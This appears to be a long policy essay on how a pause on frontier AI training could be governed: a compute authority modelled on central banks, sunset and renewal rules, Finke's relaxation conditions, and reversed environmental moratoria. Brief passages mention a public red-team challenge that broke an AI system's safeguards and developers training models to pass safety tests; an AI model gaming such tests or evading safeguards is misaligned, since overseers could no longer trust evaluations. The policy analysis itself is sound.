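Climate policy is a closer parallel to a pause than inflation policy is, because it requires governments to hold back profitable activity for decades. Governments are tempted to weaken carbon policy once firms have invested, so in 2003 Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash proposed that Britain hand it to an independent agency, as it had handed interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997.

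Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 set up a weaker arrangement. It created the Climate Change Committee, which recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance. Ministers may propose a different limit, but they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on whether policy is on track, and the government must reply.

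This advisory body has been surprisingly influential. Parliament set the first six limits at the levels the committee recommended, under governments of both main parties, and the country met the first three. The policies needed to meet later limits have been easier to undo. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 but kept the limits. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting them did not satisfy the Act's requirements. By October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, was promising to repeal the Act. A duty to explain can make ministers reluctant to reject expert advice openly, but it gives little protection once a major party is willing to campaign for repeal.

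Australia's climate agencies show how much an agency's legal basis matters. Tony Abbott's government abolished the Climate Commission, which had no basis in statute, within days of taking office in 2013. It also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, but that required an act of Parliament, and the Senate refused to pass one. The authority survived, but its supporters had not protected its budget, and it kept only a small part of its staff.

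### Where the comparison with inflation breaks down

Everyone can see whether a central bank is doing its job because statisticians publish inflation figures every month, but there is no agreed measure of AI risk. If three years of a pause pass without a disaster, supporters will credit the pause and opponents will say that the danger was never real. A compute authority could show that companies had stayed under the cap, but not that the cap was at the right level. This is a serious problem for delegation, because it is hard to tell whether a board is rightly cautious, simply slow, or starting to give in to pressure.

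A compute authority would also have fewer chances to earn trust. The Fed's rate-setting committee meets eight times a year and usually moves in small steps, so the public can learn how it behaves and the committee can correct a mistake at the next meeting. A compute authority might make one important decision a year, and if it wrongly allowed a dangerous model, nobody could undo the mistake six weeks later.

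Politicians would also gain more from forcing an end to a pause than from forcing the Fed's hand. Economists can tell a president that bullying the Fed defeats its own purpose, but lifting a pause can bring real benefits even when everybody expects it.

Posen's argument is even more troubling for a pause. If low inflation depends on a financial sector that opposes inflation, an authority that restricts compute would face investors with the opposite interest, because those who invest in AI would gain from a restart. The Second Bank of the United States suggests what can happen to an independent institution with too few supporters. Andrew Jackson vetoed its new charter in 1832, denouncing it as a tool of the rich, and easily won re-election. Congress did not create another central bank for about 80 years.

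Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, is a bigger danger when it regulates only a few. A compute authority would supervise perhaps a dozen frontier developers. These companies would know far more about their models than the authority's staff, and could offer those staff much better pay. Each company would also have a great deal riding on individual decisions, since it could ask the authority to approve a particular training run. The Fed's interest rate decisions affect thousands of banks at once, and no bank can ask for a rate of its own.

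### Designing a compute authority

The index that Cukierman and colleagues built can serve as a checklist.

| Part of the index | Weight | What earns the top score | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 20% | A term over eight years, with no power to dismiss and no other government post | Long, staggered terms for a whole board |
| Policy formulation | 15% | The bank alone sets policy and has the final word on its stated goals | The board alone decides whether the limit may loosen |
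| Objectives | 15% | Price stability comes first, and the bank prevails in a conflict | One stated purpose, to which other goals give way |
| Lending to the government | 50% | None allowed, or only on strict terms | No exemptions for the government's own training runs |

Half of the weight goes to limits on what the central bank may do for the government. The same concern applies to compute, since a defense ministry would have the best excuse for an exemption and might also be the authority's most powerful critic. If the government's own projects are exempt from the limit, companies will compete to work on them.

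Binder suggests that a single explicit target may attract less political pressure than a dual mandate. A board told to "balance safety and innovation" could justify almost any decision, so every lobbyist would have a case to make. It would be safer for lawmakers to choose the goal and write down the test for meeting it, leaving the board to decide only whether the evidence meets that test. Outside experts could certify part of the evidence.

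If members serve staggered terms of T years, a president fills 4/T of the seats in one four-year term, so T must be more than eight to keep one president from appointing a majority in that time. The Fed's 14-year terms give a president two of the seven seats in four years and four in eight. But long terms only limit a president's appointments if members stay, and Irwin notes that Fed governors in recent decades have usually left early. Barring members from working for AI companies for several years after they leave would also help. The rules on investments would have to be unusually strict, because so much of the stock market depends on AI that even a member with an ordinary index fund would profit from lifting the pause.

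Where the constitution permits, governments should be able to remove board members only for serious misconduct, after notice and a hearing, with review by a court. In the United States, Congress would have to assume that the president can fire any member at will, but it could still prevent the president from loosening the cap through firings alone. The law itself would set the cap, and the board could only loosen it, by five votes out of seven. If the rule requires five actual votes rather than a fraction of those present, a president who fires three opponents is left with four members, too few to loosen the cap. The Senate would have to confirm at least one replacement, and the law should bar temporary appointees from voting.

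The same tactic works against a board that has to act to keep a pause going. Trump's removal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025 left it without a quorum for most of that year, so it could not decide cases. Congress should therefore write the law so that the limit stays in force when the board can't act, and any tightening to match better algorithms happens automatically. The drawback is that a deadlocked board could keep a pointless pause in place. This design also can't stop a president from refusing to enforce the law, but Congress could let state attorneys general enforce it, as it has with several federal consumer laws.

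**Funding.** The Fed funds itself from its own income and needs no annual budget from Congress. Australia's Climate Change Authority shows the risk of depending on one. A levy on every advanced chip in use would give a compute authority a steady income. Fees for approving training runs would be a mistake, since the authority would then earn more by approving more runs. Legislators can still cut a protected income by changing the statute. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed, by nearly half.

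**Published reasons.** Central Banking's survey found that at 77.8% of responding central banks, the head regularly explains the bank's decisions to an outside body. A compute authority needs to explain more, because nobody can judge it by results. It should publish how each member voted and why, what evidence they relied on and what would have changed their minds, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help someone build a dangerous model. It should also log every contact with ministers and companies, and publish each entry within days. Drechsel had to reconstruct such a log for the Fed from archives, often decades later. Publishing the log carries a risk, because news of pressure may lead firms to expect a reversal. It also does little to deter a politician who wants a public fight.

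An elected government should be able to override the board, because voters may reasonably decide that its members are wrong. In the United States, Congress could do this through an ordinary act, with a vote guaranteed by a set date. Parliamentary countries could copy Canada, where the finance minister has been able since 1967 to give the central bank a binding instruction, but only in writing and in public. A compute override should take effect only after a delay. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 32,000 chips can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days, so even a temporary override could let a company train a new model before legislators had time to object.

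No Canadian minister has used the power to override the central bank. A minister who did would probably face the governor's resignation and a sharp reaction from investors, who dislike political control of interest rates. An override that lifted a compute pause might well raise share prices, so publicity alone would be a weaker deterrent.

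## Setting the end date and the conditions for lifting

Whoever has the power to lift a pause needs a date or a test to go by. Lawmakers often choose a date because it is easy to write down and nobody can dispute when it has arrived. A sunset clause ends a law on a set day unless the legislature renews it. Supporters of a pause must therefore win again each time the law is due to expire, and opponents only have to block renewal, whereas ending a permanent law would require them to win a repeal.

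### Why renewing is harder than defending

An end date can make a pause much less likely to last, as the earlier example of veto players shows. If there are three veto players, and each has a 30% chance of wanting the pause gone in any year, a permanent pause has an 87% chance of lasting five years, because all three must agree to repeal it. If the law instead expires after five years, all three must agree to renew it, and the chance of that is only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though the pause is equally popular in both cases.

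When the First Congress debated whether a tax law should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the law's repeal (Gersen, 2007, *Temporary Legislation*).

Supporters of a pause may still want a sunset, because a temporary law is usually easier to pass. Suppose a pause costs a developer an amount v each year, and the developer values each later year at δ times the one before. By Gersen's reasoning, the total cost is:

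- v/(1 − δ) for a permanent pause;
- v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) for a pause of n years.

With δ at 0.9, the developer loses 10v from a permanent pause and 4.1v from a five-year pause. If it doesn't expect a renewal, it should spend less than half as much on fighting the shorter pause. It also has little reason to seek repeal in the fourth year, since blocking renewal in the fifth is cheaper. A pause of several years may therefore face little pressure for repeal in its middle years, but a one-year term, such as New York's for data centers, is too short to have such a period.

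Gersen thinks temporary laws especially suit new risks. People often overestimate a danger that has just frightened them, and a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must face the same legislators again. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The record is mixed, since Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992.

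Gersen concedes that when a law demands costly changes and firms expect it to lapse, they will change less than they would under a permanent law, a problem that is particularly serious for a pause. Legislators will then see poor results and may end the law just when they should extend it. Developers who expected a compute pause to end after two years might move few researchers into safety work, and their lobbyists could then cite the lack of progress as proof that the pause had failed. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) gives expectations about renewal as much weight as renewal itself.

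Expiry dates also attract lobbyists. According to Roll Call's *Tax lobbying ramps up in third quarter ahead of elections* (2024), mentions of the 2017 tax cuts in lobbying filings rose by 33% in one quarter, more than a year before the cuts were due to expire. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, counted 1,359 lobbyists who had worked on expiring tax breaks between January 2011 and September 2013 (*Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders*). That was more than a tenth of all federal lobbyists registered in 2013. Businesses that benefit from a tax break lobby to renew it, but the richest lobbyists on a compute pause would want it to lapse, so they would only need to delay its renewal.

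### Five US laws with expiry dates

| Law | First term | Later votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | 1994–2004 | Senate 52–47 to extend (2004); no House vote | Lapsed in September 2004 |
| Tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 | Mostly to the end of 2010 | Senate 89–8, House 257–167 (January 2013) | Mostly permanent |
| Ban on taxing internet access | 1998–2001 | House 256–158 (December 2015), Senate 75–20 (February 2016) | Permanent |
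| Section 215 surveillance power | 2001–2005 | House 278–136, Senate 80–16, on different texts (2020) | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Section 702 surveillance power | 2008–2012 | House 235–191 for three more years (April 2026) | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |

The assault weapons ban covered certain semi-automatic guns and large magazines. In 1996 the House voted 239–173 to repeal it, but the Senate never took up the bill. In 2004 the Senate voted to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill 90–8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban lapsed seven weeks before a presidential election. Because the ban had an end date, inaction by one house, which had preserved it in 1996, was enough to end it in 2004.

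Congress put expiry dates on the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts largely to satisfy budget rules rather than to try the cuts out. In 2010 it extended them for two years, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for everyone except the highest earners. A federal ban on state and local taxes on internet access lapsed for about a year from November 2003, but Congress restored it and eventually made it permanent.

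Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed it several times, and in 2015 restored it after a lapse of about a day but ended the bulk collection of phone records. In 2020 both houses voted by wide margins to renew it again, but they passed different texts, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a final version.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies. In April 2026 House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, so Congress extended the law only to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026), but the next day Congress approved only another six weeks (Bloomberg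 Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Any renewal needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* attributes the law's lapse on 12 June to Democrats who withheld support and hard-line Republicans who opposed the program.

The surveillance continues under orders issued before the law ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that these orders stay in force until they expire. A court approved the latest annual certifications on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, expects collection to be lawful until March 2027. During a similar gap in 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with an order, and the surveillance court ruled against the company. As of 18 November, negotiators in Congress had not settled whether to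 restore Section 702 through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Five well-known laws can't establish a rule, but they suggest that renewal depends partly on who would notice a lapse right away. Nearly every taxpayer would have noticed one in 2013. When the weapons ban ended, gun makers gained at once, while the people it was meant to protect felt no immediate change. The two surveillance powers had strong support inside the government but determined opponents in both parties, and the continuing orders made a lapse less alarming. It also helps to attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass, as supporters of the offshore drilling ban did.

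A compute pause resembles the weapons ban most closely, since its end would bring immediate gains to a few companies and no visible harm to anyone else. Lawmakers could change this by giving more people something to lose if the pause ends. For example, customers who receive chips under the compute floors described earlier might lobby for renewal. Congress could also tie the pause to something developers want, such as faster permits for power lines, by having both expire on the same day and requiring a single vote to renew them. Developers would then have to weigh ending the pause against losing the faster permits, although they would certainly try to separate the two measures.

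### A pause that ended with a review process

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had studied the risks and adopted a policy for judging such experiments.

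The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let 10 of them continue as exceptions. An advisory board spent about a year and a half on its recommendations, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a process for reviewing risky proposals, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

This ending was planned, so the pause survived in the sense used here. But the pause could be lifted once a policy existed, whether or not the research had become safer. By 2021 the new committee had reviewed just three projects. After the Covid-19 pandemic, critics argued that too much risky work had escaped review, and in 2024 the White House announced broader rules. On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.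 He also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one.

This kind of condition is easy to check, and it gives officials a reason to meet it. It would be weak for a compute pause, however, because a government eager to resume training could set up a review office within weeks. The virus pause also faced much less pressure than a compute pause would, because it affected few laboratories and none of them had investors waiting for a return on thousands of idle machines.

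### Finke's criteria for lifting a limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an international cap on training compute should end. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for any test that triggers an increase in the cap. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China sign the agreement and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, damage to its reputation is the main thing that deters a great power from cheating.

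Finke judges each condition by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing the risk.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country can still leave if its own view of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

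| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
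| Conditions that the parties specify later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high score for accuracy. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether there has been enough progress. The council could estimate the overall risk of catastrophe, but governments that weigh the dangers differently might reject its estimate. It could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems.

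Specific tests can be misleading too. In one that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to lift a pause, the pause would have ended because of a safeguard that soon failed.

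A condition based on incidents has another weakness, because a quiet period under a cap is weak evidence of what more powerful systems would do without it. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. If the condition were the creation of a global AI project, it would be easy to tell when it had been met, but any country whose participation was required could prolong the cap by staying out.

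Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability, which makes sense for governments that share a strong fear of AI. For a pause under constant pressure, the order should arguably be closer to the reverse. If a condition is accurate but vague, a government that wants to resume can declare it met, and nobody can prove otherwise.

### Why treaties do not define success

Finke also looked for precedents in eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment, and found none with conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses deal mainly with countries that want to leave early. The START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 ran for 15 years, with five-year extensions, and let a country withdraw on six months' notice over "extraordinary events" that endangered its supreme interests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date and requires three months' notice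 to withdraw. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice but no reason, and no country could end it before the end of 1936.

One likely explanation is that many of these treaties were meant to be permanent. Governments don't expect a day when it will be safe to make biological weapons again, so they don't need to describe it. Under most proposals to limit AI, by contrast, development would later resume. To set the condition for resuming, the parties would have to agree on why they were pausing as well as on what to stop. One government might worry mainly about losing control of AI, and another about unemployment or military surprise. They could sign the same cap without settling that difference, but they could not write an accurate condition for lifting it.

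The closest model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they knew what limits they needed. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would instead set the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

### Five years, two more, and four months' notice

Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would draft conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The signatories would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

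The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. A signatory that gave notice when an outsider started building would therefore be free to train by the time the site was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

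The proposal lets governments act before they know exactly what would make AI safe, which is a considerable strength. Its main weakness is that a country that wanted to resume training could reject every draft condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead of all of them. That would remove most vetoes, but the United States and China would probably each insist on keeping theirs.

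A fixed cap might also become ineffective before the five years were over. Even at the low estimate of algorithmic progress, training becomes 3 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run at the draft treaty's limit would, after five years, match a present-day run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the compute used to train Grok 4.

Withdrawal could also spread quickly. If one major power gave notice, the others would have four months to prepare their own training runs, and few would want to be the last to start. The first notice from the United States or China would probably end the agreement for everyone.

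### Four designs and how to game them

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | How opponents could game it | How supporters could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The limit ends | Delay the renewal vote; prepare to race | Tie renewal to an essential bill |
| Renewal by default | The limit continues | Cut the inspectors' budget; hide repeal in another bill | Prevent a vote on ending it |
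| Test judged by experts | The limit continues | Train models to pass the test; influence who judges it | Keep raising the standard |
| Cap that rises on a schedule | The limit loosens | Bring the next increase forward | Postpone increases without evidence |

The biggest problem with a fixed end date is the race on expiry day. In the earlier stockpiling example, a firm paid $30 million to keep a block of capacity idle throughout a pause, and having it ready at the end was worth $100 million. If the pause lasts two years and everyone knows the end date, the firm can hold the block for only the last three months, at a cost of about $3.75 million. Stockpiling is then profitable even if the chance of expiry is only 4%. The firm can also use those months to collect data and test its methods on runs below the cap. Finke warns that the agreement might have to restrict such preparations too, which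 would make it harder to enforce.

The continuing orders under Section 702 suggest a remedy. A regulator could issue each developer its own one-year order and stagger the start dates. If the law lapsed, the orders would run out over the following twelve months instead of all at once. The first developer released would have an advantage, so the regulator should assign the dates by a new lottery each year.

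**Renewal by default** is the strongest protection against a lapse. In the three-player example, the pause has a 97% chance of surviving each decision, compared with 34% if everyone has to agree to renew it. But supporters could keep a pointless pause in place by preventing a vote. The law should therefore guarantee a public vote on ending the pause, perhaps every two years, and require evaluators to report beforehand on what has changed.

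A pause could be lifted once a system passes a test judged by experts. Developers will train models on anything that resembles a published test, so the experts should keep some tests secret and let outside attackers try to break the system for months. They also need to fix the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, those who want a permanent ban can raise it after every success, and those who want to resume can lower it when a deadline approaches. The market leader's interests are hard to predict, because it might prefer that everyone, including itself, keep failing.

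**A cap that rises on a schedule.** No single day brings full freedom under this design, so there is less to race for. The danger is a schedule that looks strict but slows little. Suppose the cap starts at the size of the largest current run and doubles each year, while without a limit compute would grow fivefold. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year in both cases, effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows sixfold under the cap and 15-fold without it. A year's progress then takes

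ln 15 / ln 6 ≈ 1.5 years

At a factor of 60, it takes only about 1.2 years.

Developers would also plan their investments around each promised increase and treat any postponement as a broken promise. It would be sensible to let the regulator skip an increase after bad test results, but to require a new law to bring one forward.

A national pause could combine several of these features. The cap would continue by default, legislators would be guaranteed a vote on it every two years, and meeting a test set in advance could start a gradual increase at any time. This would be harder to pass than a simple two-year halt, because developers would see that it might last. It would also be hard to copy in a treaty, since a government that disliked the default could refuse to sign or give notice of withdrawal.

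## Learning from environmental moratoria that were reversed

Governments and companies have halted drilling, fracking, forest clearing, mining and whaling. Like a compute pause, each halt blocked an activity that someone hoped to profit from, for a benefit that was hard to see from year to year. Several ended early, and four of those are documented well enough to show who wanted the halt lifted and what changed just before it ended.

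### An annual ban meets an oil price spike

For 26 years, starting with the 1982 budget, Congress blocked oil leasing off most of the US coast. It attached riders to the Interior Department's annual funding that barred the department from spending money on leasing in the protected areas. *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources* (2008), a briefing written three weeks before the riders ended, says they covered nearly 86% of the seabed under federal control. President George H. W. Bush added a separate ban in 1990, which Bill Clinton extended to 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*.

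Oil prices nearly doubled in 2008 and reached a record high. In July President George W. Bush canceled the presidential ban, and Republicans made drilling a theme of that year's election. Democratic leaders in Congress left the rider out of the bill that funded the government that autumn, so it expired on 30 September (Hagerty 2010, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*). By the end of the year oil cost less than $40 a barrel (Congressional Research Service, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*). If the budget year had ended three months later, Congress might well have renewed the rider.

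Oil companies had wanted the riders gone for decades, so their lobbying alone can't explain why the ban ended in 2008 and not in 1998, when oil was cheap. According to the 2008 briefing, high gas prices drove the push to end it. Lobbyists probably still mattered, because they and their allies in Congress were already calling for repeal when drivers became angry. In 2006 the House passed a bill to end most of the ban, but the Senate did not agree.

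A neighboring ban, which covered most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico, survived the same price spike. Congress had enacted it in 2006 through an ordinary statute that lasted until 2022, so it needed no vote in 2008, and it ran its full term. This is only one comparison, and Florida politicians in both parties defended the ban to protect tourism. Still, the comparison suggests that a compute pause enacted for several years would be safer from reversal than one that needs renewal every year, because an annual vote will sooner or later coincide with a shock.

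Little drilling followed the lapse. The Obama administration proposed opening part of the Atlantic in March 2010, but gave up the idea after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that April. By 2025 the government had not held a new lease sale off the Atlantic coast or California.

### New Zealand repeals its exploration ban

In April 2018 New Zealand's Labour-led government announced that it would grant no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Greenfield (2018) reported that the decision surprised the industry but did not affect the country's 22 existing exploration permits. Discoveries under those permits could still lead to mining permits of up to 40 years. Parliament put the ban into law that November, with an exception for onshore exploration in the Taranaki region.

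The National and ACT parties promised at the 2023 election to repeal the ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration, and formed a government with New Zealand First. On 31 July 2025, Parliament passed the repeal by 68 votes to 54 (EHN's *New Zealand greenlights new offshore oil and gas search despite climate pledges*). Shane Jones, the minister who led the repeal, had stood beside Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern when she announced the ban, according to RNZ's *Coalition parties call for opposition not to re-ban oil and gas exploration* (2025). The repeal also changed the stated purpose of the minerals law from "manage" to "promote", according to the business ministry's page on the *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025*.

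The ban was probably not the main cause of the gas shortage that ministers blamed on it. Opponents of the repeal argued that new exploration would take a decade to yield gas. If so, exploration after 2018 could hardly have supplied customers by 2025. ExxonMobil, Petrobras, Anadarko, Statoil and Shell had all given up exploration areas or sold assets before the ban. Hulbert and Seo's *New Zealand Exploration Comeback* lists the 2014 oil price crash and Covid-19 alongside the ban as reasons for the slump. The government's better argument was that the ban also scared investors away from existing fields, but Labour's Megan Woods replied that investment in those fields had reached a record after 2018. Opponents of a compute pause could similarly blame it for a fall in share prices that had several causes.

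WWF-New Zealand's *'Deranged' return to offshore oil exploration ignores science* accuses the government of being captured by the fossil fuel industry. The winning parties had campaigned on the repeal, so capture isn't needed to explain it. Industry influence is a more plausible explanation for the details of the policy. The government set aside NZ$200 million to attract drillers, and a late amendment gave ministers discretion over which former permit holders must pay to clean up old wells. Critics say taxpayers could end up paying for the cleanup, while the ministry says the change balances public risk and investor confidence.

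The repeal also had a credibility problem, because Labour promised to restore the ban. Its leader, Chris Hipkins, did not accept a request from Prime Minister Christopher Luxon to support exploration for at least ten years (RNZ (2025)). But Labour said it would honor existing permits, which gave companies a reason to obtain them before the next election. Seven companies had applied by the time Spargo wrote *Companies push to gain offshore exploration rights in New Zealand*. The first new permit, in July 2026, went to an Australian company that planned to start by studying old survey data, according to Schuler (2026), in *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*.

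Horizon Research (2026) found voters divided on the reversal, and the November election produced no clear winner. At the end of that month, Luxon was still looking for a coalition partner, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026). A party that hopes to restore a lapsed compute pause should be careful about copying Labour's promise, because developers would rush to get approvals if it agreed to honor every training run approved during the lapse.

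### England lifts a fracking moratorium for 35 days

Unlike Victoria's constitutional ban, England's fracking moratorium was not written into law. After fracking near Blackpool set off earthquakes, ministers announced in November 2019, weeks before a general election, that they would refuse the consents companies needed. The Conservative manifesto promised not to support fracking unless science "shows categorically that it can be done safely" (quoted in Drill or Drop, *Campaigners welcome U-turn on fracking moratorium*, 2022).

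Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia was cutting gas deliveries to Europe and international gas prices were at record highs (S&P Global's *UK lifts moratorium on shale gas fracking as part of domestic energy* (2022)). Her government said two days later that it would lift the fracking moratorium, and did so on 22 September in a written statement. The official reason was energy security (DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022)). Jacob Rees-Mogg, then business secretary, argued that the country needed residents near the sites to "tolerate a higher degree of risk and disturbance" (Drill or Drop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022)).

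The manifesto's condition had not been met. A British Geological Survey review published the same day found that fracking earthquakes were still difficult to predict. So the government had decided to accept more risk, without evidence that the risk had fallen. But the gas crisis was real and new, and a government facing it in 2019 might never have imposed the moratorium. This reversal is therefore a borderline case under the test suggested earlier, which is whether the same facts would have prevented the pause.

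Fracking was unpopular with many Conservative MPs whose voters lived near possible sites. On 19 October a Labour motion to ban it led to chaotic scenes in the Commons, and Truss resigned the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, returned to the manifesto position on fracking on his second day in office. The *2022 Statement on Shale Gas Exploration* (Shapps, 2022) formally reinstated the moratorium on 27 October, 35 days after the government had formally lifted it.

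The industry's trade body, UKOOG (2022), had welcomed the lifting of the moratorium "given the new geopolitical realities", much as ministers had justified it. The industry and the government agreed, but their statements don't show who persuaded whom. In October the fracking company Cuadrilla was still arguing that the country was in an energy crisis (Cuadrilla's *UK Government Reimposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing in England* (2022)), but the government reimposed the moratorium. The change of prime minister explains both decisions better than lobbying does. The lobby was also small, since companies had fracked only three shale gas wells in England.

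Nobody fracked a well during those 35 days, because permits and equipment take longer than that to arrange. A lapse of the same length in a compute pause would be riskier. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a developer with about 83,000 idle chips could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time. The moratorium's quick return is more encouraging. Sunak could readily justify reinstating it because a published condition had plainly not been met, even though that condition had no legal force.

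### How opponents dismantled the Amazon soy moratorium

The Amazon soy moratorium began in 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked soy to the destruction of the rainforest. The trading companies that buy about 90% of the Amazon's soy agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on newly cleared land, and later set July 2008 as the cutoff date. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pact was meant to be temporary and survived through short extensions. In 2016 the parties agreed to continue it until they judged that broader environmental governance was good enough.

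The soy pact had a large effect on deforestation. Before it, nearly a third of the growth in soy area came from clearing forest directly, and afterwards almost none did. Rausch and colleagues cite an estimate that the pact cut deforestation by 35% (1.8 million hectares) over ten years in areas at risk from soy. Meanwhile, the Amazon's soy area more than tripled, because farmers planted on land that others had cleared earlier. The conservation group Imaflora reports that deforestation fell 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the districts the pact monitored (NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*), but stricter government enforcement contributed to that fall. Some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado, the savanna south of the Amazon.

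Farm groups dispute that the pact worked at all. In court they relied on a study that found no reduction in deforestation. Experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) criticized that study's methods. The other side had interests too, since WWF's Swiss branch funded the work by Rausch and colleagues.

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land, but the pact penalized them even for legal clearing. In AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026), a lawyer for the farm federation of Mato Grosso, Brazil's top soy state, complains that farmers had little say in rules that could make them lose their buyers. That is a fair objection to a private agreement with so much market power. The economic complaint is weaker, because Rausch and colleagues found no consistent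 effect on the prices farmers received. They also calculated that soy farms had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that they could legally clear, less than 1% of the soy area. They suspect that much of the opposition came from people who profit as the farming frontier advances.

Opponents could not vote the soy moratorium down, so they made it expensive for companies to take part. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law that denied state tax benefits to companies in agreements stricter than national law. The benefits were worth $308 million a year, according to ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation*. That is roughly $6 a tonne across the state's 2025 harvest of 51 million tonnes. The president of the state's soy growers' association said that traders would have no "peaceful sleep" until the agreement was "extinct".

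The second attack targeted the monitoring. In August 2025 Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, opened a cartel case against two trade associations and 30 exporters after a complaint from the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress. The growers' association and the national farm confederation backed the complaint (All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned*). The agency ordered the traders to stop sharing purchase data and stop their audits, without which nobody could have checked compliance. Companies faced fines of up to 20% of turnover. The agency's tribunal postponed the order until 1 January 2026.

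The tax law took effect on the same day. A Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, had suspended the law but restored its tax clause after submissions from the state, its legislature and the farm confederation. Sources told Reuters that traders were leaving to keep their tax benefits (*Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil*). In January, major traders and their lobby group, Abiove, quit the pact (Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*). By July, the pact's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

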